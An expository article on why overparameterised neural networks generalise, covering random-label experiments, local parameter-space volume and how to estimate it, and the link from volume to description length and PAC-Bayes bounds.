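# Parameter volume, sharpness and generalisation in trained neural networks

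## Overfitting, and networks with more parameters than data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The network generalises if its outputs are also right for examples outside that set. Researchers have long asked why some trained networks generalise and others do not. One family of explanations is based on where training ends in parameter space, the space of all possible parameter settings. Volume and sharpness both describe that location. Volume is the amount of parameter space in which networks behave much as the trained one does, and sharpness is how fast the network's error rises when its parameters change slightly. The idea that large, flat regions are associated with good generalisation dates from the 1990s, and researchers have tested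 and disputed it since.

### Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

Write θ for the vector of a network's N parameters and f(x; θ) for its output on an input x. Fixing θ fixes the function. In an image classifier, x is a list of pixel values and the output is a probability for each class. A loss ℓ scores one prediction against the correct label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs 0.105 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The training loss is the average over the n training examples,

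L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)).

Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers this number by moving θ in small steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a small batch of the examples for each step.

The test loss is the same average over examples that played no part in training. It estimates the expected loss over the distribution from which the data come, which nobody can compute directly because nobody knows the distribution. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in their survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, take the absolute value of the difference and call it the generalisation error.)

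A network can have a small gap between training and test loss and still perform badly. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a loss of 2.30 on both training and test data, so its gap is zero, but it is useless. *NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture by Isola (2024), describes the opposite extreme, a filing cabinet that stores every training pair and looks up the answer on request. Its training error is zero, but it cannot answer for a new input.

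A network overfits when it fits its training data in ways that do not carry over to new data, so its performance on test data is poor or gets worse. Isola illustrates this with noisy points scattered around a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 20 has enough freedom to fit the noise, and it swings wildly to do so. A perfect fit is not necessarily overfitting, because networks often fit every training example and still do well on test data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) adopt the term "benign interpolation" for this in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

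### The course of the two losses

The training loss generally falls throughout training. The test loss often falls at first and then rises, which the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) calls the classic sign of overfitting. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains this pattern with a classifier for cats and dogs. The network tends to start by learning the features that really distinguish the two animals, because these reduce the training loss most. Later it learns features that happen to fit only the training pictures, and the error on new pictures starts to rise.

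Practitioners guard against this with early stopping. They hold back part of the training data as a validation set, measure the error on it during training, and keep the parameters that gave the lowest error. The validation set has to be separate from the test set, because using the test set to choose the stopping point makes the test score an unreliable estimate of performance on new data.

Test loss often rises after its initial fall, but not always. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting. Test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and fell to 59.80% by the end of training. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, they saw no benefit from stopping early. In some settings, test loss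 falls a second time after its rise (double descent), or test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data (grokking).

Every example held back for validation is one the network can't train on, so a measure that detected overfitting without test data would be useful. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose one for data in which some labels are wrong. Their method counts the training examples whose predicted label changes from one pass through the data to the next, smooths the count, and stops training at its first minimum. In their experiments, that minimum falls close to the point of lowest test error. Past that point, the network starts to fit the wrong labels in earnest, and its predictions also become unstable on more than half of the correctly labelled training examples. Training data alone can therefore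 provide a useful signal of overfitting, at least when label noise is the main cause. But the rule relies on an observed correlation, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it fails in some cases.

A second reason to want such a measure is that a validation score shows that a network generalises, but not why.

### Why the number of parameters is the wrong measure

Classical statistical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap by the capacity of a model class, meaning the flexibility of the set of functions from which training selects one. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the capacity is small and the data plentiful, then with high probability training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, including the one training selects. The capacity of neural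 networks is related to their number of weights. A network with more parameters than training examples therefore loses this guarantee and would be expected to overfit, though Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the mathematics does not make overfitting certain.

Even in theory, the number of parameters is an unreliable guide to flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α but infinite VC dimension. This means that the right α can make the signs of the sine wave match any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points. Isola gives the opposite example, h(x) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ f(x) + (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰) g(x), where f is an enormous network and g a tiny one. The combined function h has an enormous number of parameters but in practice behaves like g.

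Zhang and colleagues settled the matter for neural networks with experiments on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images fall into ten classes. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random. Because the random labels have no connection to the images, nothing a network learns from them can raise its expected test accuracy above 10%, the rate for random guessing. They trained the same architectures on the true labels and on the random ones, with the same optimiser and settings. The results below are for training without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

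| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

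The small Inception network fits both sets of labels perfectly, but the gap between its training and test accuracy is about 14 percentage points with one set and 90 with the other. Its parameter count is the same in both cases, so the count can't explain the difference. Parameter count doesn't predict generalisation across architectures either. The largest network in the table, a fully connected network with three hidden layers, has a test accuracy on true labels 33 points below that of the small Inception network.

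Zhang and colleagues also found that networks could fit images made of random noise. When only a fraction of the labels was random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with that fraction. On ImageNet with random labels, training accuracy reached 95.20%, but test accuracy was only 0.11%. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor, so ease of training does not distinguish the networks that generalise either. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that a proof that the optimiser converges may give no information about generalisation.

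All four networks are heavily overparameterised, meaning that they have many more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly. The Inception network has 33 parameters per training image, and in the slides for a conference talk under the same title, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) give a ratio of 179 for a Wide ResNet, another image network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a direction along which they have n different positions, and gives each input one hidden unit that switches on just before its position. The first input then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights in order, each correcting the output for the next input without changing the earlier ones.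 For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours as in the experiments, this comes to 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has about twelve times as many, though in a different arrangement.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label result rules out one defence of the classical account, that SGD reaches only a small and simple part of what the architecture can express, so the effective capacity is low. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, training and test error would have to be close. Test error cannot be low with random labels, so training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero. Explicit safeguards do not explain most of the generalisation either, since they add only a few points of accuracy. The Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% without either.

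Later work supports a narrower use of the parameter count, which is to predict how much a network could memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random data, which can only be memorised, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also reports that storage grows roughly in proportion to size in small transformers trained on random labels, but at 0.78 bits per parameter, so the constant depends on the set-up. The parameter count does not show how much of this capacity a given network has used. The random labels of CIFAR-10 amount to about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter of the Inception network.

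### What separates the two networks

The two trained Inception networks share an architecture, an optimiser and a set of images, and both have a training accuracy of 100%. Only their training labels differed. Some property of the parameter vector θ that training produced must therefore distinguish the network that generalises from the one that does not, and the question is which property.

Zhang and colleagues later proposed a minimum test for any answer, which Wilson (2025) quotes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. A measure cannot be a good measure of generalisation if it is the same for networks trained on natural data and on randomised data. Parameter count fails this test because both networks have the same number of parameters. Wilson agrees that parameter count is a poor proxy for complexity but sees no mystery in the experiments. A Gaussian process, a statistical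 model much older than deep learning, reproduces the behaviour on CIFAR-10 with partly altered labels. In his view older theory already explains it, since networks that fit their data and also compress to a small file provably generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues are not persuaded by explanations based on the simplicity of a single network, because the length of a description depends on the language used, and a change of language can make a simple network complex. The theorem Wilson relies on holds for a code fixed before anyone sees the data, but its bound is useful only if that code gives a short description of the network that training finds. Much of the case for volume and sharpness depends on whether the architecture itself supplies such a code.

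### The Hessian and the KL divergence

Most measures of the region around θ rely on one of two tools. One is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. At a minimum, a small step δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, so the eigenvalues of H give the curvature in different directions. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and be trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 1. With the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², every entry of the Hessian is 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. From a minimum, a step of length 0.1 that increases both weights equally raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01. A step of the same length that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the loss at zero.

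In the same example, the weights (½, ½) and (100, −99) both fit the training point perfectly and have the same Hessian, but on the new input (1, −1) the first pair predicts 0 and the second predicts 199. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models generally, all solutions that minimise the loss have the same curvature, so curvature cannot be used to identify the ones that generalise well. In deep networks, curvature varies between solutions, so this argument does not settle whether it can be used that way there.

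The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over the outcomes, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. Suppose a trained network gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after a small change to its weights it gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the second distribution from the first is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats. The calculation does not use the correct label, so it measures any change in the network's behaviour, including an improvement. The change raises the loss from 0.105 to 0.223 if the first class is correct and lowers it from 2.30 to 1.61 if the second is, but the KL divergence is 0.037 in both cases.

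### The intended direction of each measure

Some of the measures increase as others decrease, which can easily confuse readers. The third column applies to networks with the same training loss.

| Measure | What it is | As complexity grows |
|---|---|---|
| Local volume | Size of the region around θ in which the network behaves nearly as it does at θ | Falls |
| Flatness | How far the parameters can move before the loss rises appreciably | Falls |
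| Sharpness | How much the loss rises when the parameters move | Rises |
| Description length | Number of bits needed to transmit the network and then the data with its help | Rises |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | Exponent with which the volume of near-minimal loss shrinks as the tolerance on the loss goes to zero | Rises |

These entries describe what each measure is meant to do. The following sections cover whether it does so in trained networks, and whether that helps to identify overfitting. A complex function is not necessarily overfitted, since a network may need one to capture real structure in its data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) predicts that, among networks with low training loss, those that generalise better will have larger volumes. It also predicts that volume will shrink during ordinary training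 as the network learns. If both predictions are right, a fall in volume during training is not by itself a sign of overfitting.

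## Local volume: what it measures and how it is estimated

To test these predictions, researchers have to measure local volume. They first decide which parameter settings count and how to measure the region those settings fill. They then estimate the region's volume, because nobody can compute it exactly in a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters.

### The neighbourhood of a trained network

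Let the trained parameter vector θ be the anchor. Scherlis and Belrose choose a threshold ε and a cost function C that gives every other parameter vector a score of zero or more. The anchor's neighbourhood is the set of points that can be reached from it along a straight line on which the cost stays below ε, and the local volume is the size of this neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is a star domain, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from the anchor to each of its points. A network is therefore excluded if the cost reaches ε anywhere on the line between it and the anchor, however well the network performs.

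The straight-line rule makes the region measurable because the distance r(u) from the anchor to the boundary along each unit vector u completely describes a star domain. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) introduced the estimation method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They applied it to a "basin", the points in a neighbourhood of the minimum with loss below a cutoff, but left "neighbourhood" undefined. The straight-line rule removes this ambiguity, and Scherlis and Belrose point out that the method in fact measures the star domain.

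The loss volume uses the average loss on a dataset. Huang and colleagues used this version with a cutoff of 0.1. The KL volume instead uses the KL divergence from the anchor's outputs, averaged over a set of inputs. The KL version is stricter. For example, a network that is as accurate as the anchor but gives different probabilities for the harder images can lie inside the loss neighbourhood but outside the KL neighbourhood.

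The KL cost is always zero at the anchor, but the loss may not be. A language model's loss stays well above 0.1 because text is never fully predictable, so a fixed loss cutoff of 0.1 would leave the neighbourhood empty. Scherlis and Belrose also expect KL neighbourhoods to be more compact and to fit the star shape better, but they give no measurements to support this.

### Why plain volume can be infinite

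The obvious measure of a region is its ordinary volume, which weights all of parameter space equally but can be infinite for neural networks. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give the example of a model with two weights that predicts w₂w₁x, so only the product of the weights matters. Suppose the loss is low whenever the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The pairs of positive weights with low loss then fill a band between two hyperbolas, which extends along both axes for ever and has infinite area.

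In this example the straight-line rule solves the problem. Straight lines from the anchor (1, 1) that stay inside the band miss most of it, and the part they reach has an area of about 0.68 by Fan and colleagues' formula. The anchor (3, ⅓) gives the same area, because moving from one anchor to the other stretches one axis by 3 and shrinks the other by 3. In a real network, one can likewise multiply the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next by α without changing the outputs, if the units between them are ReLUs. But if the first layer has N₁ weights and the second has N₂, this rescaling multiplies the volume by α^(N₁ − N₂), and the two numbers are rarely equal. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling each random direction to the size of the weights in each layer.

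The straight-line rule does not help with weights that have no effect. Scherlis and Belrose found that several pixels in their set of handwritten digits were never used, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value and the neighbourhood extends infinitely in those directions.

They solve this by measuring the region with the distribution from which the network's initial weights were drawn, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The local volume is then the probability that a fresh random initialisation lands in the neighbourhood. It cannot exceed 1, and a weight that has no effect does not reduce it. But a Gaussian centred on zero is denser near zero, so a small neighbourhood of a given size and shape has a smaller local volume when the anchor's weights are large. EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, mentions in a blog post that one could centre the Gaussian on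 the anchor instead.

### Estimating volume from random directions

For ordinary volume, the estimator follows from a change to polar coordinates. Think of the neighbourhood as a bundle of very thin cones with their tips at the anchor. In a space of N dimensions, the cross-section of a cone at distance t grows as t^(N−1). Adding up the cross-sections from 0 to r(u) gives a volume proportional to r(u)^N. Averaging over all directions gives

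V = ω_N · E[r(u)^N], with ω_N = π^(N/2) / Γ(1 + N/2),

where ω_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. If the boundary is at the same distance R in every direction, the formula gives ω_N R^N, the volume of a ball, as it should.

In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction by giving every parameter an independent Gaussian number and scaling the whole vector to length 1.
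2. Find the radius by binary search. Try a distance and compute the cost there, go further out if it is below ε and come back if it is above, and halve the step each time.
3. Raise the radius to the power N.
4. Repeat for k directions, average the results and multiply by ω_N.

The Gaussian measure changes step 3. The power r^N comes from integrating t^(N−1) from 0 to r, and the Gaussian version multiplies t^(N−1) by the Gaussian density at distance t along the line before integrating. This integral stays finite even if the radius is infinite.

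The method evaluates the cost function but needs no gradients. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 directions per network, and Scherlis and Belrose usually drew 100. Fan and colleagues drew 500, which required 50,000 passes over the dataset for each volume. Binary search needs fewer passes, because twenty halvings fix the radius to about one part in a million. It assumes that the cost crosses the threshold ε only once along the line. If the cost rises above ε and then dips below it again, the search can return a crossing beyond the true edge.

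Because the radius is raised to the power N, the number of parameters, the volumes are so extreme that researchers work only with their logarithms. In a network with 31 million parameters, shortening every radius by 1% divides the volume by about 10^135,000.

### The quadratic case, and the link to curvature

There is an exact answer when the cost is quadratic, so that a step δ from the anchor costs ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the cost. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, the cost at distance z is ½hz², which reaches ε at z = √(2ε/h). The neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with these distances as its semi-axes (its radii along the principal directions). The volume of an ellipsoid is ω_N times the product of its semi-axes, and the product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H, so

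V = ω_N (2ε)^(N/2) / √det H, or V ∝ ε^(N/2) / √det H.

In the quadratic case, curvature therefore determines volume, and doubling the curvature in every direction divides the volume by 2^(N/2). Near any anchor, the KL cost is approximately quadratic with no linear term, because it is zero at the anchor and never negative. The loss has this form only when the anchor is a minimum.

The formula gives an infinite volume if any eigenvalue is zero, because the determinant is then zero. This happens for the model with two weights in the previous section, whose eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Overparameterised networks have many such flat directions. A common fix is to add a small constant c to every eigenvalue, which gives a flat direction the length √(2ε/c) instead of infinity. A commenter on *Hessian and Basin volume*, an online post about curvature and volume, objects that this hides the most important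 quantity, the number of flat directions. The objection is reasonable because m flat directions contribute a factor of c^(−m/2) to the volume, so if two networks differ in m, the arbitrary choice of c can decide which has the larger volume. The number of flat directions also changes the exponent of ε at small thresholds, and the local learning coefficient measures this exponent.

### Why a typical estimate is far too small

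The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples of directions is the true volume, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Take an ellipse with semi-axes 1 and 100, and let r be the distance from its centre to its edge in a given direction. The area is 100π, so r² averages 100 over all directions. But half of all directions lie within 45° of the short axis, where r² is below 2. Two-thirds of the average comes from the 1 in 90 directions that lie within 1° of the long axis, where r² is in the thousands. A handful of random directions will probably miss these and give far too small an area.

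In many dimensions, random sampling has no realistic chance of finding such directions. Take an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half of radius 1 and half of radius 100. The true volume is ω_N × 100^500, or ω_N × 10^1,000, which is the volume of a ball of radius 10. This is the geometric mean of the radii. Along a direction u, the radius obeys

1/r(u)² = Σᵢ uᵢ² / Rᵢ²,

where Rᵢ is the i-th semi-axis and uᵢ the part of u that lies along it. A random direction divides its squared length almost evenly between the short axes and the long ones. So 1/r² is close to ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10,000, and r is about 1.41. Raised to the power 1,000, this gives about 10^150 instead of 10^1,000, so the estimate is too small by some 850 orders of magnitude. The directions that supply most of the true average have a radius of around 71, and roughly one direction in 10^850 is like that.

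The error also can't be detected from the samples themselves. For this ellipsoid, single-direction estimates have a standard deviation of about ten orders of magnitude, so a hundred of them would look fairly consistent even though every one would be more than 800 orders too low. (In their appendix, Scherlis and Belrose state that this spread grows in proportion to N, but their own expression for the variance of 1/r² implies growth as √N when the eigenvalues vary by about as much as their mean.) Scherlis and Belrose argue that a few exceptionally long axes make the problem worse in real networks.

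Jensen's inequality gives the general reason. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

E[log V̂] ≤ log V,

where V̂ is the estimate. The two sides are equal only if every sample gives the same answer. Drawing more directions helps very little. When Fan and colleagues went from 50 directions to 500, their estimates grew, as one would expect if the largest radius found so far dominates the average.

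For the ellipsoid, a typical r² is the harmonic mean of the Rᵢ², which for a quadratic cost equals 2ε divided by the mean eigenvalue of the Hessian. An uncorrected estimate therefore depends mostly on the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace), whereas the true volume depends on their product. *Hessian and Basin volume* makes the same criticism. A few very steep directions can dominate the sum, so two networks with different uncorrected volumes may differ mainly in those directions, and the estimate may miss differences in the flat ones.

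### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose's correction is a form of importance sampling. It over-samples the directions that contribute most to the volume, then divides by the amount of over-sampling. They draw a random unit vector u as before and multiply it by a preconditioner, a matrix P that stretches flat directions and shrinks steep ones. P has determinant 1, so it leaves volumes unchanged. They then measure the radius r along the new vector v = Pu and average r^N / |v|^N in place of r^N.

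For the ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, the ideal P multiplies the long axes by 10 and the short ones by 0.1. In the new coordinates the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 10, so the ratio r/|v| is 10 in every direction and one sample gives the correct volume. For any quadratic cost, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−½).

Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large network, so Scherlis and Belrose use a stand-in for its diagonal that takes almost no extra computation because the optimiser already stores it. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter, known as its second moment. A larger average suggests that the loss is steeper in that parameter.

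Scherlis and Belrose compared several preconditioners on a network with 4,810 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian, using 3,000 directions for each. Adam's second moments, the exact diagonal of the Hessian and a fast approximation to that diagonal all raised the estimate substantially and by similar amounts. The full Hessian, which would be perfect for a quadratic cost, gave almost the same result as no preconditioner. They call this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the neighbourhood, but they can't explain why restricting the preconditioner to scaling individual parameters helps so much. The result implies that the cost is probably not quadratic all the way to the boundary, even at a threshold of 0.01 nats, in which case the determinant formula would be a poor guide to the size of this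 neighbourhood.

Researchers could rank the preconditioners without knowing the true volume because large overestimates are so unlikely. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds its mean by a factor of 10^m with probability at most 10^(−m). The volume estimate is never negative and its mean is the true volume, so the chance of an overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−100). Estimates from different preconditioners differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so the larger of two estimates for the same network is almost certainly more accurate. Trying a hundred preconditioners and keeping the largest estimate raises the bound on the chance of an overestimate by only a factor of 100.

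This argument does not extend to comparisons between networks. Both estimates are then lower bounds, and one may be further below its true value than the other, perhaps because the preconditioner works better for one anchor. Scherlis and Belrose therefore report uncorrected estimates alongside the corrected ones. However, the uncorrected estimates can depend heavily on which directions are sampled. For one image network, a single direction out of 1,000 dominated the estimate.

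Their best-known figure is for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimate the probability that a random initialisation would land in its neighbourhood, at a threshold of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, as

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

that is, 1 in a number with 360 million zeros. Spread over the parameters, this comes to about 39 bits each, more than the 16 or 32 bits that a weight usually takes up in a file. Rounding a weight to the precision of such a file hardly affects the model's behaviour, so 39 bits looks too high. Some of the excess is probably underestimated volume. Some may arise because training has moved the weights to values that are rare under the initial distribution. The KL divergence in this estimate is also an average over only 20 text sequences (10,926 tokens, the units into which a language model splits text), a thin sample of what the model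 can do. The figure is best read as a lower bound on the probability for one set of choices.

### Straight lines, ground truth and thresholds

Low-loss regions extend well beyond the points that a straight low-loss line connects to the anchor. Earlier work found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) reports evidence that special solutions are connected by straight low-loss lines to very many others, even where ordinary pairs of solutions are not. The size of a loss neighbourhood can therefore depend heavily on the choice of anchor. Fan and colleagues accept that the method always underestimates the full region, but argue that a local measure may still be more useful. The full region may be infinite, and test loss can vary widely across it, so its total size may reveal little about the network that training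 found.

Other methods drop the straight-line rule. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, count how many settings of a network's binary weights give each value of the loss. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, count the settings that give each combination of training and test accuracy, in networks with up to about 152,000 weights. Both use the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the weight settings that estimates how many settings share each score (the loss or the pair of accuracies). Each visit to a score raises its estimate, and the walk is more likely to move towards scores with low estimates. Once it visits all scores about equally often, the estimates are in the right proportions. These counts are not tied to an anchor, so they measure how common a behaviour is across parameter space, not the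 volume around one network. Pakman and colleagues note that their volume also depends on test performance, whereas the volume in Scherlis and Belrose and in Fan and colleagues depends on the training loss.

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, also measure volume around an anchor, but they don't require the loss to stay low along the straight line from the anchor to each point. At each distance from the anchor, they average a weight over all directions, and the weight falls exponentially as the loss rises. Sampling directions uniformly at random would miss most of the low-loss points, so they use sequential Monte Carlo, which starts with a large set of sample points, introduces the loss in stages and, at each stage, replaces high-loss points with copies of low-loss ones. They tested the method on a perceptron, a single-layer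 network for which statistical physics gives an independent answer in the limit of infinitely many weights. Their estimates approached that answer as they increased the number of weights from 40 to 320.

No such check exists for star-domain estimates on networks of practical size. Scherlis and Belrose write that it is unclear how far their estimates are from the true values. They suggest thermodynamic integration, a slower sampling method, as a possible reference. Fan and colleagues argue that errors do not matter if they are smaller than the differences between networks, as they were in most of their experiments. Their rankings were the same with 50 directions as with 500, although this does not rule out a bias shared by both runs.

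The threshold is also arbitrary. On Pythia, the estimated volume changes with ε roughly as the quadratic formula predicts, so raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would make the neighbourhood about 15 million orders of magnitude larger. This changes the exponent by only about 4%, but volumes at different thresholds are still not comparable. Very small and very large thresholds also cause practical problems. At 10⁻⁶ nats, rounding errors stopped the binary search from converging for an image network, and above about 10 nats the Adam correction made the Pythia estimate worse. When Fan and colleagues repeated their experiments with thresholds ten times smaller, every volume shrank and the main trends held. But for networks trained to separate two interleaved spirals of points, the choice of threshold could change which of two networks had the larger estimated volume.

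## The argument that a small volume means poor generalisation

Volume would be useful for detecting overfitting if a small volume meant poor generalisation. The argument that links the two starts from the opposite case, a network with a large volume, and has three premises:

1. The networks in the neighbourhood of a trained network all behave much as it does.
2. A sender can tell a receiver which neighbourhood training reached in a number of bits equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability under the initialisation distribution.
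3. A model that takes few bits to name, and that fits the data, generalises.

If the premises hold, a trained network with a large volume generalises, so a network that fits its training data but fails on new data has a small volume. The premises still allow a network with a small volume to generalise well, so they do not justify using a small volume to detect overfitting.

### Describing a network in bits

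The second and third premises come from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, according to which the best model of some data is the one that minimises the combined length of the model's description and the data's description given the model. Hinton and van Camp applied this principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They imagine a sender and a receiver who both know the inputs and the architecture, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and the corrections needed to turn its outputs into the right ones. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. For a classifier, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, the total length of the corrections is therefore the total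 training loss. A network that memorises noise needs fewer bits for the corrections but more for the weights.

The number of bits needed to send the weights depends on the code. If sender and receiver agree to code every weight to the same precision with a Gaussian centred on zero, this number grows with the sum of the squared weights, and minimising the total description length amounts to ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp call this a terrible waste of bits, because many weights could be sent at very low precision without harming the predictions. The code also fails to account for the fact that a numerically small weight can carry a lot of information in its later digits.

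Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, measured precision directly by placing a box around each solution, with edges parallel to the weight axes, inside which the network's outputs barely change. To identify the box, the sender repeatedly halves the permitted range of each weight, using one bit each time to indicate which half contains the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. A weight between −1 and 1 that tolerates an error of 0.1 needs at most five halvings, while one that tolerates only 0.001 can need eleven. Up to a constant, the total number of bits is minus the logarithm of the box's volume. The box is a forerunner of the KL neighbourhood because the tolerance applies to the outputs, not the loss.

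They then trained networks to find large boxes. One task had 200 noisy training points, and no classifier could have an error below 9.27%. Ten networks trained this way came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten trained in the ordinary way ended 1.1 to 1.4 points above it. The networks had only 20 hidden units, so the demonstration was very small.

### The bits-back argument

A neighbourhood contains many networks, and the sender may pick any of them. The bits-back argument shows how many bits this freedom saves. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the idea first to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp. Both parties agree in advance on a prior distribution P over weights. Training produces a posterior distribution Q over acceptable weights.

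1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw one precise set of weights from Q, and transmits it with the code for P.
2. The sender transmits the corrections for these weights.
3. The receiver now has all the training data, runs the same training procedure and obtains Q. From Q and the weights, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

The sender could have used the random bits to carry another message, so their length is subtracted from the total. Sending the weights w takes a length of −log P(w), and the length subtracted is −log Q(w). The precision to which the sender writes the weights adds the same amount to both. The expected net length is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, which is the KL divergence KL(Q‖P).

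To get from here to volume, let Q be the prior restricted to the neighbourhood A. It is zero outside A and P(w)/P(A) inside. The ratio Q/P is then 1/P(A) at every point of A, so

KL(Q‖P) = −log P(A),

which is minus the logarithm of the local volume. For example, suppose P is uniform over 1,024 settings and the neighbourhood contains 64 of them. Naming one setting takes 10 bits, the choice among 64 returns 6, and the net cost is 4 bits, or −log₂(64/1,024). Any other posterior on the same neighbourhood costs at least as much. Scherlis and Belrose use a uniform posterior in their MDL formula, which costs slightly more than −log P(A) when the prior is Gaussian.

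The KL cost is a theoretical code length, not the size of an actual compressed file. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) describes bits-back coding as often impractical, and *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) notes that an earlier compression method inspired by the bits-back argument is not designed to reach the KL cost.

### From bits to a bound on test error

A counting argument supports the third premise. A network with a true error rate of 10% has a probability of 0.9^10,000, or about 2^(−1,520), of labelling 10,000 independent examples correctly. There are only 2^1,000 names of 1,000 bits, so the probability that some network with such a name and an error rate of at least 10% labels every example correctly is at most 2^(−520). There are so many 2,000-bit names that the same calculation rules nothing out for them. The sender and receiver must assign the names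 before they see the data, because otherwise they could give a short name to whichever network happened to fit.

PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this reasoning from single networks to distributions over networks. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved them for an arbitrary prior. The prior doesn't have to be accurate, and a poor choice makes the bound weak but not false. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a later version. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

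KL(ê ‖ e) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)] / (n − 1),

where ê is the training error and e the true error, both averaged over networks drawn from Q. The left-hand side treats the two error rates as the biases of two coins. A simpler and looser form is

e ≤ ê + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)] / (2(n − 1)) ).

We can replace KL(Q‖P) with −ln P(A). For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(n/δ) is 12.2. If the neighbourhood has probability 2^(−100), the KL term is 69.3 nats and the true error exceeds the training error by at most √(81.5/19,998), or 0.064. If the probability is 2^(−1,000), the KL term is 693.1 nats and the excess is at most 0.188. Dividing the volume by 2^900 only about triples the bound on the excess. If every network in the neighbourhood fits the training data perfectly, the first form of the theorem gives much lower limits on the true error, 0.8% and 6.8%.

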